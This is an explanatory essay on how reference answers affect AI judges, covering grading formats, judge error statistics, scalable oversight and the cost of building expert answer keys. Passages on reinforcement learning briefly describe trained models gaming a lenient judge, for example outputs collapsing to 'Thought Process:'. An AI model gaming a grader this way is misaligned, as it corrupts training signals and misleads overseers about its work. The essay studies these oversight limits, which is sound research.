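# Reference answers for AI judges, and tasks too hard for humans to write them

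## AI judges, reference answers and the oversight problem

An AI judge is a language model that assesses the output of another model. Companies and researchers use AI judges to score new models on tests and to produce the feedback that models learn from, mostly because human graders are slow and expensive. Judges can also attempt to mark essays and pages of working, which a simple program that marks multiple-choice tests cannot do. The person who sets up the grading often supplies a reference answer, which graders treat as correct and compare other answers against. A full set of reference answers is called an answer key. An answer key for school arithmetic costs little to produce, but answer keys for much of the work that developers would like AI systems to do are expensive, and for some of that work there may be nobody who can write one.

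*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the grading with a bookshop bill that two chatbots had to work out. Benjamin buys five science-fiction novels at $20 each, three history books at $30 each and two philosophy books at $45 each. The correct total is $280, but one chatbot answered $115 and the other $295.

### One answer, or two side by side

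In single grading, the judge's prompt contains the question, one candidate answer and an instruction to rate it, either on a scale (such as 1 to 10) or as correct or incorrect. In pairwise grading, the prompt contains two candidate answers, and the judge picks the better one or declares a tie. Pairwise verdicts are relative. In the bookshop bill example, a judge could reasonably prefer $295 to $115 because it is closer to the right answer, even though both are wrong. The order of the answers can also affect the verdict. When Zheng and colleagues showed GPT-4 pairs of very similar answers and then swapped their positions, it gave the same verdict only 65% of the time. The usual remedy is to run each pair in both orders and count a win only if the judge prefers the same answer both times.

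In reference-free judging, the judge is given only the question and the candidate answer. To reject $295, it has to work out the bill itself or at least detect an error in the addition. Reference-guided judging adds the reference answer, $280, to the prompt and tells the judge to compare the two answers. The judge can then reject $295 because it differs from $280, without solving the problem.

Comparing an answer with a reference is easier than solving the problem, but it isn't trivial. A candidate might write "$280.00" or "two hundred and eighty dollars", and a program that matches characters will reject both if the reference is written differently. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of errors in automatic grading, describes an audit in which widely used mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of rewrites that were mathematically identical to the reference,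 depending on the configuration. So a language model can be useful for grading even where a complete answer key exists.

A reference is a looser standard for open-ended tasks than for questions with a single correct answer. *L2-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of how well models support second-language education, has a judge decide whether a response meets one criterion at a time. The judge's prompt includes an expert reference, which is an answer that a qualified person wrote or checked. The judge is instructed to use it as a guide to what a good response looks like, but warned that other answers can be valid.

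### GPT-4 and the bookshop bill

The practice of giving judges a reference answer stems largely from a mistake GPT-4 made on the question about Benjamin's books. Zheng and colleagues asked GPT-4, then the strongest model available to them, to compare the two chatbots' answers. GPT-4 correctly worked out the three subtotals as $100, $90 and $90, but added them up to $295 and declared the second chatbot correct. When the researchers gave it the same question without the chatbots' answers, it correctly answered $280, so it made the mistake only when it was shown a wrong answer.

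They first told the judge to solve the problem step by step before grading. This helped, but GPT-4 often repeated the exact mistake in the candidate answer. They then had GPT-4 answer the question in a separate conversation, without seeing the candidate answers, and pasted the result into the judge's prompt as the reference. On ten mathematics questions, each judged with the candidate answers in both orders, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 cases with the ordinary prompt, 6 with the step-by-step prompt and 3 with the reference.

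Twenty judgments is a small base, and the judge was a model from March 2023. Nobody now worries about whether a frontier model can add up a bookshop bill. What deserves attention is where the reference came from. GPT-4 wrote it and no person checked it, which makes it a synthetic reference, and it could help only because GPT-4 was able to solve the problem in the first place. Even on that footing it was shaky. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, went back over the GPT-4 references for the 40 mathematics and reasoning questions in the same test set and found 15 of them either wrong or supported by invalid reasoning. (The same researchers found that expert-written references brought every judge they tested closer to human experts.)

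### Three jobs for one answer

The number 280 can do three different jobs, and it is easy to slide from one to another without noticing.

It can help the judge grade. For this the number has to be in the judge's prompt, as above.

A researcher can also use a trusted answer to measure how good the judge is. The researcher keeps the 280 out of the prompt, lets the judge rule on $295, and then compares the ruling with the truth. An answer that the judge never sees, and that serves only to score the judge, is called a withheld answer. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "golden set" for a collection of prompts and responses with trusted labels that serves this purpose. A project can use trusted answers for both jobs at once. Krumdick and colleagues scored their judges against the verdicts of human experts, and separately varied whether the prompt contained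 a reference. But a high score from a judge that had the reference in its prompt is evidence of how well it compares responses with a reference, and only very weak evidence of how well it would judge without one.

The last job is to supply a reward for training. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which Gupta and Joshi describe as the basis of most open reasoning models, a model produces several attempts at a question. A checker compares each attempt with the answer key and returns a reward of 1 or 0. The training step then makes the rewarded attempts more likely. One common method, Group Relative Policy Optimization, gives each attempt an "advantage" equal to its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a model tries Benjamin's bill eight times and gets the right answer, $280, three times. The average reward is 0.375 and the standard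 deviation is about 0.48, so each right attempt gets an advantage of about +1.3 and each wrong one about −0.8. If the checker also accepts one wrong attempt that gives $295, the average becomes 0.5, and that attempt gets an advantage of +1, the same as each right one.

This is why a judge's mistakes matter more in training, where they shape what the model learns to do, than in a test, where they distort a score. Gupta and Joshi conclude that random errors mostly slow learning down, while wrong acceptances that the model can learn to trigger may stall the training or wreck it. In one case they describe, a judge tended to accept responses that opened with stock reasoning phrases, and 94% of the trained model's outputs ended up as the words "Thought Process:". Automatic scoring also doesn't remove the need for people. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues,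 2026) points out that the scoring runs by itself once the answer exists, but every new task still needs a new answer, test or comparable standard.

### Counting a judge's mistakes

Measuring a judge's accuracy requires a set of answers already known to be right or wrong. Suppose a reference-free judge marks 200 answers to sums like Benjamin's, half of which are correct. The counts below are invented, but they use the error rates that *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses for illustration.

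| | Right answers | Wrong answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts | 90 | 30 | 120 |
| Judge rejects | 10 | 70 | 80 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 200 |

The true-positive rate is the share of right answers that the judge accepts, here 90 out of 100, or 0.9. The false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers that it accepts, here 30 out of 100, or 0.3. The $295 answer would be one of those 30. Precision is the share of accepted answers that are right, here 90 out of 120, or 0.75.

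Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two graders after a correction for chance, where 0 is chance level and 1 is full agreement. The judge's verdicts are correct for 160 of the 200 answers, so the agreement is 0.8. The judge accepts 60% of the answers, and half of the answers are right. A judge that accepted 60% at random would therefore be correct half the time (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.5). Kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, which gives (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6.

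If the questions are harder and only 20 of the 200 answers are right, the same judge, with the same two rates, accepts 18 of the 20 right answers and 54 of the 180 wrong ones. Precision falls from 0.75 to 0.25 and kappa falls to about 0.28, although the judge has got no worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Since right answers tend to get rarer as tasks get harder, judges would be less trustworthy on hard problems even if their error rates held steady.

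Collot and colleagues therefore argue against choosing judges by precision or kappa. They recommend balanced accuracy, the average of the share of right answers a judge accepts and the share of wrong answers it rejects, which is 0.8 in both of the cases above. Their argument is sound when we know which answers are right. Kappa is still common (Krumdick and colleagues report it), and a reader comparing kappas from two studies needs to know what share of the answers in each were right.

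The same two rates determine how far a judge distorts a model's score. If a share *x* of a model's answers is right, the judge will report

reported share = (true-positive rate × *x*) + (false-positive rate × (1 − *x*)).

A model that is right half the time gets a reported score of 60%, and one that is right a tenth of the time gets 36%. The judge inflates both scores, and it inflates the weaker model's score more. It also shrinks the gap between them from 40 points to 24. The true gap is multiplied by 0.6, which is the judge's Youden's J, the rate at which it accepts correct answers minus the rate at which it accepts incorrect ones. Gupta and Joshi explain that purely random errors scale the learning signal in training by the same factor.

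Anyone who knows the two rates can run the formula backwards and recover the true score. But learning the rates takes answers that people have already labelled, so the correction requires some of the labelling that the judge was supposed to avoid. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* proves that when the judge is no more accurate than the model under evaluation, no correction method can cut the number of true labels needed by more than half. This is the normal situation at the frontier, because the newest model may well be better than any judge available to grade it.

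### When nobody can write the key

The wider problem is called scalable oversight. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives two definitions of it. Amodei and colleagues (2016) defined it as the effective use of limited human oversight in training AI models. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines it as "the problem of supervising systems that potentially outperform us" on most of the skills a task requires.

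A teacher with ten thousand bookshop bills to mark is short of time. An answer key fixes that, because somebody works out the answer, 280, once, and a judge or a program can then mark every bill against it. An answer key would also help a teacher who has to mark a proof she can't follow, but she is short of ability rather than time, so she can't write the key herself.

Tasks differ in how hard it is for people to write a reference answer. Some need only a qualified person and some time. Krumdick and colleagues paid financial professionals to write questions on matters such as lease accounting, and each question and its answer took about an hour to create and verify. Harder problems are ones that only a few people in the world could solve, and only over weeks. Those people can still write a reference, but few others can check whether it is right. Some tasks need more fields of knowledge than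 one person has. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) addresses these with weaker labels, which rule out a wrong answer without giving the right one.

Superhuman tasks are the hardest level, where no available expert can solve or fully check the task in a realistic time. The definition needs both conditions because a person may be able to check a solution that they could never have found. But checking also gets harder, and Yang and colleagues note that evaluators may need a model's help to find errors reliably once tasks approach or exceed expert difficulty. Someone then has to establish that the model's help is reliable.

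Proposals for overseeing such work have existed since at least 2018, but there is little evidence that they succeed on it. *Comprehension Audits* finds progress in limited scenarios and no documented case of a frontier lab using a scalable oversight protocol in production. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) considers the best-known proposals, including debate, in which models argue opposing sides before a judge, and calls it unclear whether they work for research tasks that lack a well-defined standard of success. Bowman and colleagues used questions with known answers because otherwise they could not have told whether the oversight had succeeded.

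Suppose nobody knew what Benjamin's books cost. The judge would have to decide whether $295 was correct without a reference answer. Researchers couldn't measure how often it was wrong, and a model trained on its judgments would learn to give whatever answers the judge accepted.

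## What a reference answer does for an AI judge

A judge without a reference has to solve the problem before it can compare answers, and solving it is usually the harder part. A mistake in the solution reverses the verdict. For example, a judge that miscalculates Benjamin's bill as $295 will pass the chatbot that answered $295 and fail one that gave the correct answer, $280. With a correct reference, the judge only has to compare answers.

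There is some direct evidence that judges grade this way. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, asked a judge to pick out the false answers in HaluEval, a set of questions that each come with a correct answer and an invented one. When the judge saw the question and the answer, it flagged 54% of the correct answers as false. When it saw only the answer, it flagged 20%. Their explanation is that the question prompted the judge to form its own idea of the answer, which it then used as a reference, often a bad one. (The two prompts also differed in wording, so they don't claim to have isolated the cause.)

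If an AI judge makes mistakes because it lacks the solution, letting it work out the solution should help about as much as providing it. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) tested two small judges built on the same base model on JudgeBench, a benchmark of answer pairs in which one answer is correct. Both were right about 66% of the time when they answered immediately. One reached 84% when it could reason at length before its verdict, and the other reached 88% when it received a reference written by OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.6. The difference between 84% and 88% was not statistically significant.

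### Five judges and 200 questions

*No Free Labels* (Krumdick and colleagues, revised April 2026) tested the mechanism most thoroughly. Experts in business and finance wrote 160 questions with worked answers, and the researchers added the 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, Zheng and colleagues' test set. Six models answered all 200 questions, for a total of 1,200 responses. Three people graded each response, and the researchers discarded the 13% on which the graders reached no clear verdict.

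Five of the six models then served as judges. All five date from 2024 and range from OpenAI's GPT-4o down to Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model from Alibaba. Every judge had also taken the exam, so the researchers knew which questions it could answer and could look at its grading on those questions separately.

Each judge graded with no reference, with a reference it wrote itself, and with one written by a human. The table gives Cohen's kappa between the judge and human graders when the judge graded one response at a time.

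| Judge | Could answer: no reference | Could answer: own | Could answer: human | Could not answer: no reference | Could not answer: own | Could not answer: human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| Phi-4 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.65 |
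| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.57 |

Averaged over the five judges, a human reference raises kappa by 0.17 on questions the judge could answer and by 0.54 on questions it could not. Without a reference, the judges' verdicts on questions they could not answer are close to random guesses, but a reference lets them grade those questions about as well as the others.

Kappa also falls when right answers are rare, as the 200 invented answers in the previous section showed, and right answers probably are rarer on questions that a judge failed. So the gap between the two "no reference" columns may be partly an artefact. But the pairwise results rule out base rates as the main explanation, because there every pair contains exactly one correct and one incorrect response. In that format GPT-4o, grading with its own references, scored 0.86 on questions it could answer and 0.16 on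 questions it could not. (The 2025 version of the study put the same fall at 0.78 to 0.14.)

Synthetic references that nobody has checked help on the questions where the judge needed the least help, but on the rest, the judge compares the candidate's answer with its own mistake. Having the judge commit to an answer before it grades, as Zheng and colleagues did with GPT-4, has the same problem.

Krumdick and colleagues found that judges accepted more wrong answers when marking their own responses than when marking other models'. A human reference narrowed this gap, which was especially large when the judge had no reference or used one it had written.

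### Wrong references and verified ones

To test whether references have to come from people, Krumdick and colleagues used GPT-4o's own answers as references, taking only those that the human graders had marked correct. They compared these with human references and with two deliberately bad kinds. A "wrong" reference was a human answer edited to reach a false conclusion, and a "random" reference was an answer to a different question.

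In the 2025 version, kappa was 0.69 with human references and 0.61 with the verified GPT-4o ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. Kappa was 0.46 with no reference, 0.50 with a random one and 0.21 with a wrong one. The reference's correctness therefore matters, but who wrote it makes little difference.

That is useful because checking an answer is often quicker than writing one. It doesn't extend the use of references very far, though, because the verified set covers only questions that GPT-4o got right. Somebody still had to write the answers to the questions it got wrong, which are the ones where judges most need a reference.

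Judges did poorly with wrong references, which is the more worrying result. They seem able to ignore a reference that is obviously about something else, but a plausible reference with a false conclusion leads them to reject correct answers. The faulty references in MT-Bench are the plausible kind. One question asks for the area of a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3). The area is half the absolute value of −3 − 3, which is 3. GPT-4 dropped a minus sign in its reference, computed 3 − 3, and concluded that the area was zero and that there was no triangle. A judge that follows this reference will fail every model that answers 3 and pass any model that makes the same sign error.

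An AI judge occasionally disregards the reference answer. In one case, the reference had swapped the definitions of annuities and IRAs, two kinds of retirement product. GPT-4o identified the error and marked the correct response as correct. Krumdick and colleagues saw this several times, but only with GPT-4o.

In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) measured how often judges override a reference in this way. They replaced the correct references in four question sets with false ones, and counted a verdict as accurate if it followed the reference the judge was given, true or false. On SciQ, a set of science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8% when the replacement was a random answer from elsewhere in the set, and by 22 points when it was a plausible false answer. The most common error was rejecting a candidate answer that matched the false reference.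 Accuracy barely fell when the false reference matched the judge's own answer.

Overriding a wrong reference is useful, but a judge that wrongly overrides a correct one loses its help, and this is most likely when the judge is confident in a wrong answer. Newer judges do this much less. OpenAI's GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any of the four sets, and the open model Qwen3-30B lost 49 points on SciQ in its ordinary version but 14 in the version that reasons first. A modern judge will therefore usually follow a good reference, and presumably a bad one too, so the reference's accuracy matters more than it did in 2024.

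### A small judge with the key against a large one without

If comparing answers is easier than solving problems, a weak judge with a reference answer might beat a strong judge without one. Krumdick and colleagues made a similar claim in 2025, that Qwen 2.5 7B with human references agrees with people better than GPT-4o does with synthetic ones. Their tables support this when the judges marked one response at a time, with a kappa of 0.63 for Qwen and 0.52 for GPT-4o. But in pairwise grading, GPT-4o was ahead, by 0.64 to 0.56.

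The April 2026 revision also reports F1, which combines precision and the true-positive rate. Qwen leads GPT-4o by 0.85 to 0.77 on single responses, and the two are nearly level in pairwise grading, at 0.85 and 0.86. Qwen with the human key scored higher than GPT-4o with no reference in both formats.

Two studies from November 2026 repeat the contest with current models, with different results. Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026), in *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, used 755 questions about perovskite solar cells, such as the median efficiency of cells made in a certain way. They computed the correct answers from 45,441 records of experimental devices. An open model answered every question using six ways of searching the literature, ranging from no search to direct database queries. Only 20.4% of its 4,530 answers were right. Three judges marked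 the model's answers: Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and two small open models that run on a single consumer graphics card. Balanced accuracy in the table is calculated from the two rates before it.

| Judge | Reference | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Balanced accuracy | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | yes | 97.7% | 0.1% | 0.988 | 0.982 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | no | 69.3% | 11.1% | 0.791 | 0.557 |
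| Qwen3-14B | yes | 83.4% | 10.3% | 0.866 | 0.673 |
| Qwen3-14B | no | 58.9% | 45.7% | 0.566 | 0.087 |
| Qwen3-8B | yes | 92.7% | 17.0% | 0.879 | 0.621 |
| Qwen3-8B | no | 77.6% | 58.0% | 0.598 | 0.112 |

Both small judges with the answer key beat Opus without it, on kappa and on balanced accuracy. When Han and colleagues gave Opus up to eight passages retrieved by the search, its kappa rose only from 0.557 to 0.576, which did not make up for the missing key. This is unsurprising, since eight passages are not enough to work out a median over hundreds of papers.

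The key came with a marking rule, for instance that a median counts as correct within 5%, and the judges without the key didn't have the rule either. Some questions were also ambiguous about which devices to include. So part of what Opus lacked was knowledge of what the question-setters meant, which skill in photovoltaics couldn't have supplied. This makes the gap larger than it would be in a pure test of problem-solving, but I wouldn't call the comparison unfair, because references for real tasks often carry this sort of information too.

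Subramanian found that most cheap judges given a reference were about as accurate as models that reasoned without one. The study tested 14 "decision models", cheap judges that return a probability for each possible verdict without writing any text. On JudgeBench, they were right between 67% and 85% of the time without a reference. With a reference from GPT-5.6, eleven of them scored between 90.3% and 93.4%. With reasoning and no reference, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 94.7% and GPT-5.6 scored 93.1%.

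The two results are consistent because they depend on what the strong judge could do by itself. A frontier model can solve most JudgeBench problems, so it has little need of a reference answer, and the cheap judges were in effect using GPT-5.6's solution. Opus had no way to work out the solar-cell statistics, so having the reference answer mattered more than whether the judge was a frontier model or one that fits on a desktop computer. A weak judge with references therefore beats a strong one without them on questions the strong judge can't answer, but we shouldn't expect the same on other questions.

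### Generous judges and strict ones

A judge that can't solve a problem could be too generous or too harsh. *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer* (Kranti and Vajjala, 2026) tested judges in three languages and found that, without a reference, they tended to give wrong answers too much credit. Adding the reference reversed as many as 85% of the verdicts in some settings, though the typical figure was lower. Where the changes were compared with a sample of human annotations, the two generally agreed. The small judges in the solar-cell study were also too generous, accepting about half of all wrong answers when they had no key.

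Such lenient grading can reverse a ranking. Without the answer key, both small judges ranked the system that had done no searching first out of six, although only 4.2% of its answers were right. One of these judges, Qwen3-14B, had also written those answers.

Opus was better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but it still accepted 46.6% of the wrong answers that came from database queries, compared with between 6% and 11% for the systems that searched text. The database system was the best of the six, so Opus was worst at spotting the errors of the strongest system. Showing Opus the queries and their results cut the 46.6% to 26.0%, and giving it the answer key cut it to 0.8%.

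Judges can also be too strict. Opus without the key rejected 30.7% of the right answers, and the judge in Kumar and colleagues' experiment flagged more than half of the correct ones. Wrong rejections and wrong acceptances can cancel out in the total. With the retrieved passages in its prompt, Opus marked 20.8% of the answers as right, almost exactly the true 20.4%, but it rejected a third of the right answers and accepted 8.9% of a much larger number of wrong ones. Anyone who looked only at the total would have concluded that the judge worked well without a key.

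### How much of the gain is mechanical

Kumar and colleagues measured how much a reference helps an AI judge, using 500 pairs of correct and invented answers from HaluEval. The judge's balanced accuracy was 0.645 when it was given only the question and the candidate answer, 0.852 when it was also given the background passage containing the relevant facts, and 0.919 when it was given the correct answer instead of the passage. Two repeat runs with the correct answer gave nearly the same figure.

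They warn that part of this last gain is mechanical. A correct candidate answer repeats the reference, so the judge can recognise it by matching the words, and it wrongly flagged only 4.4% of correct answers. They consider the share of invented answers caught to be the fairer comparison, and that rose only from 0.850 with the passage to 0.882 with the reference. So about three quarters of the improvement over the passage came from judging correct answers, which the judge could do by matching words.

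Whether to discount this gain depends on how the score will be used. Someone who has an answer key and only wants answers marked benefits when the judge only has to match answers to the key. But the 0.919, like any score obtained with the reference in the prompt, is a poor guide to how well the judge would do without one.

A related worry is that the human graders whose verdicts served as the standard in the finance study also saw the human reference. They were told to grade as if it were correct, even if they found a mistake in it, and the AI judges were also told in their prompt that the reference was always correct. Two graders who use the same reference will agree more often than two who don't, whether or not it is right. Krumdick and colleagues had every reference checked at least twice, so the effect on final answers is probably small.

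A mismatch between the question and the reference could matter more when graders check intermediate steps. In one published example about a loan, the question gives the value of the collateral as $550,750,000, while the reference uses $550,744,248.99. The ratio comes to 34.53% either way. But the guidelines told graders to fail a response whose intermediate steps disagreed with the reference, with some allowance for rounding. A grader who took the guidelines literally would have had to fail a response for using the number in the question.

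### Tasks with many good answers

A reference can make a judge less accurate when a task has many correct answers, unlike the questions discussed so far. Kumar and colleagues asked the same judge to find false sentences in machine-written summaries of news articles. Its balanced accuracy was 0.769 with the original article and 0.565 with neither the article nor a reference. With a good human-written summary in place of the article, its accuracy was about the same as with neither, at 0.552. With both, it was 0.618, so adding a correct reference removed most of the gain from the article.

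When the judge had both the article and a reference summary, it flagged 70% of the true sentences as false, compared with 31% when it had only the article. The paper's explanation is that a true sentence may cover something the reference summary left out, so the judge finds no support for it there.

Subramanian saw the same pattern on RewardBench 2, where the judge picks the best of four responses and many requests have no single checkable answer. Eleven of the 14 cheap judges did worse with a reference than with a checklist of qualities to look for.

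The problem also appears with factual questions when the reference is incomplete. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) counted the errors of judges that graded 624 answers against references. They wrongly accepted 5 answers and wrongly rejected 66, mostly where the reference had left out an acceptable answer. A match with the reference is therefore strong evidence that an answer is right, while a mismatch is weaker evidence that it's wrong.

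Other results on open-ended work are more favourable. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) tested eleven open judges on five datasets and found that, on average, they were better at choosing between two responses when they had a reference from a frontier model, whichever frontier model wrote it. I suspect the results differ because of how the judge uses the reference. It can help the judge see which of two responses is better when the judge treats it as an example of good work, but it causes problems when the judge treats it as a complete list of what a response may contain.

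### Easy questions and hard ones

Suppose a judge is grading answers to questions that have one right answer. Without references, it gives the right verdict on 90% of the questions it can solve and 60% of those it can't. With references, it is right on 95% of both. These numbers are invented, but they follow the pattern of the finance study.

References raise the judge's accuracy by 5 points on items it can solve and by 35 points on items it can't, so the overall gain depends on the share of items it can solve. If it can solve 80% of them, it is right 84% of the time without references (0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 60), and references add 11 points. If it can solve only 20%, it is right 66% of the time without references, and they add 29 points.

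The assumption most open to doubt is that the judge does equally well on both kinds of item once it has the key. This roughly held in the finance study, but it may fail where the answer is long or can take many forms. The small decision model that scored 88% on JudgeBench with references scored only 79% on the problems about code, where the reference was a summary of a few sentences at most. If we lower the invented figure for unsolvable items from 95% to 80%, the references help less, but they still add about twice as much to the hard set (17 points) as to the easy one (8 points).

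People can solve some problems that an AI judge can't. The finance experts correctly answered questions that GPT-4o got wrong, and references like theirs are clearly worth having. But as judges improve, the problems they can't solve are increasingly likely to be hard for people too, which makes references hardest to get where they would help most.

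## What expert reference answers cost to produce

Nine salaried analysts at a financial services company wrote the finance references that Krumdick and colleagues gave their judges. The 160 questions took about an hour each, and the analysts received no extra pay. Harder questions cost far more. For *Soohak*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) paid mathematicians up to $3,623 for a single question with its solution. The cost depends on how many hours each stage takes, who does the work, and how much of it fails review.

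### From recruitment to replacement

Recruiting experts takes time, even before they start writing. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of how well models do professional work in 44 occupations, required at least four years' experience, then a video interview, a background check, a training course and a quiz. The experts hired had 14 years' experience on average. Son and colleagues emailed mathematics departments and individual researchers. Of the 86 people who submitted accepted questions directly to them, 72 came through this outreach and 14 came unprompted.

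The expert then has to write a question that has one checkable answer and that current models tend to get wrong. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (Stump, Calvo Cortes and colleagues, 2026) collected 100 research-level mathematics questions this way. Its guidelines asked for a unique answer that nobody could guess, and its software rejected any question that more than three of five leading models answered correctly. Questions that pass such filters take longer to write as models improve. One of Son and colleagues' contributors recalled that in 2025 a single research paper was sometimes enough for a hard problem. As models got better at searching the literature, contributors increasingly had to combine ideas from several specialised papers.

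Writing out the full solution is slow, but it can expose mistakes, so it is useful even when the judge will see only the final answer. Several of the Leipzig contributors found a mistake in their own construction while writing it out and had to change the answer they had already submitted.

Next, other people check the work. In the finance study, some of the analysts reviewed every answer, and a reviewer who found an error proposed a replacement, which went through the same review. Each GDPval task had at least three human reviews, and the average was five. Somebody also has to settle disagreements between reviewers. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) adapted an existing set of health conversations to Japanese medicine. One specialist revised each case, two other physicians reviewed it independently, and a group centred on the paper's physician authors ruled on every objection.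 For Soohak, two reviewers compared models' solutions with the contributor's, consulted the contributor when the solutions conflicted, and corrected 87 items.

Many questions are rejected before they reach the final test. *Humanity's Last Exam* is a broad academic test whose organisers logged more than 70,000 attempts to write a question that leading models couldn't answer correctly. About 13,000 questions met that standard and went to expert reviewers, and Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) kept 2,500, or 19% of those reviewed. Rejected questions can still be useful. Son and colleagues used 99 of theirs, which had contradictions or missing assumptions, to build a separate test of whether models can detect that a question makes no sense.

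An answer key also loses its value if models train on it. Son and colleagues had contributors sign non-disclosure agreements, let only two reviewers see a question before its author committed to including it, and deleted any question its author withdrew. Secrecy is harder to maintain when the company paying for the questions is also being tested on them. OpenAI financed FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark run by the research organisation Epoch AI. According to *Thinking Machines* (2025), OpenAI had access to nearly all the problems and solutions, while Epoch held back 50 for independent testing.

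Finally, the questions become too easy as models improve. In May 2026 the best model solved 44 of the 100 Leipzig questions in a single attempt, and in September the best solved 91. Some of the rise is because the September models could search the web and run code. The set can still rank weaker models, one of which solved 41 in September, but it can measure little further improvement in the strongest. Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026) report in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* that each generation of mathematics tests since 2021 has needed rarer expertise and more checking than the one before, and that models have mastered each one sooner.

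### A cost formula

Most of this fits into one line:

cost per item = (writing hours + number of checks × hours per check) × hourly rate ÷ share of items that survive review.

As a hypothetical example, suppose an expert spends six hours writing and solving a question, two other experts each spend three hours checking it, everyone charges $150 an hour, and 60% of questions pass. Each attempt takes 12 hours and costs $1,800. Five attempts cost $9,000 and produce three usable questions on average, so each usable question costs $3,000 and a thousand cost $3 million.

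The survival rate could change the estimate most. If only 19% of questions survived, as in the expert review for *Humanity's Last Exam*, each usable one would cost about $9,400. Five checks instead of two would raise the original $3,000 estimate to $5,250. The formula somewhat overstates the cost of failure, because it assumes every rejected question goes through all the checks. If reviewers caught every bad question at the first check, the cost would be $2,700. The formula also leaves out recruiting, settling disputes and maintaining secrecy, which would all raise the cost.

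The budget also needs to cover replacing reference answers when they stop being useful. A $3 million set costs $1 million a year if it stays useful for three years, but $9 million a year if it lasts four months.

Projects rarely publish every part of what their reference answers cost, but *ORCA* (2026), a test of translating data-science code, comes close. A large translation took about an hour and a half to write and an hour to verify. At $24 an hour, that is $60, not counting any rejections. All the tasks together took about 1,400 hours, or about $33,600.

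GDPval allows a rougher estimate. On the 220 tasks that OpenAI released, a professional needed 404 minutes on average to do the task, worth $361 at the median US wage for the occupation, and 109 minutes to assess a finished piece of work, worth $86. If each of the five reviews took that long, a task would cost about $790 and the full set of 1,320 just over $1 million, with more than half of that spent on reviews. The true cost is probably higher because, as Patwardhan and colleagues note, median wages understate what such experienced people charge, though reviewing a task description may take less time than assessing finished work.

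### What published sets took

For open-ended work, the reference is often a rubric, a list of criteria that a good answer should meet. For *PaperBench*, Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) worked with an author of each machine-learning paper to write rubrics for judging whether an AI system had reproduced the paper's results. HealthBench, the source of the Japanese health cases, has physician-written rubrics for 5,000 conversations, according to *ClinConsensus* (2026). FrontierMath has conventional answers instead of rubrics, and its problems take specialists "hours to days to solve", according to a description quoted in *First Proof* (2026).

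The table marks sets from before 2026 as history, because their makers were writing for much weaker models.

| Set | Date | People | Expert time | Payment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 2024–25, history | over 70 mathematicians | hours to days to solve one problem | – | 350 problems |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2025, history | nearly 1,000 contributors | – | $500,000 in prizes | 2,500 questions |
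| No Free Labels | 2025, history | 9 analysts | about 1 hour per question | ordinary salaries | 160 questions |
| PaperBench | 2025, history | rubric writers and an author of each paper | several full days per rubric | – | 20 rubrics, 8,316 criteria |
| HealthBench | 2025, history | 262 physicians | – | – | 5,000 conversations, 48,562 criteria |
| GDPval | 2025, history | professionals with 14 years' experience on average | 6.7 hours per task, 1.8 per assessment | valued at $361 and $86 | 1,320 tasks |
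| Soohak | 2026 | 105 contributors | often a day or more per hard question | $36 to $3,623 per accepted question | 1,141 questions |
| Benchmarks in Leipzig | 2026 | 49 mathematicians | mostly one three-day workshop | none | 100 questions |
| ORCA | 2026 | 9 annotators and senior experts | 35 minutes or 2.5 hours per task | $24 an hour | code-translation tasks |
| JHealthBench-L | 2026 | 8 physicians | – | – | 79 cases, 1,022 criteria |

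The payments understate the cost, because much of the labour was free or nearly free. The prize money for *Humanity's Last Exam* averages $200 per question, but it went to only 550 of the 2,500 questions: $5,000 for each of the best 50 and $500 for each of the next 500. Everyone else worked for a chance at a prize and a place on the list of authors. The Leipzig mathematicians took no payment. Thirty-five of them spent three days at the workshop, where they wrote most of the 100 questions and also spent some time trying out the models on their own research. That works out to about one working day per question, or $1,200 at $150 an hour, before anyone else had checked it.

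Work that relies on experts' goodwill is hard to scale. Mathematicians may give up three days to find out what the models can do, but they are unlikely to do so every four months.

### What experts charge

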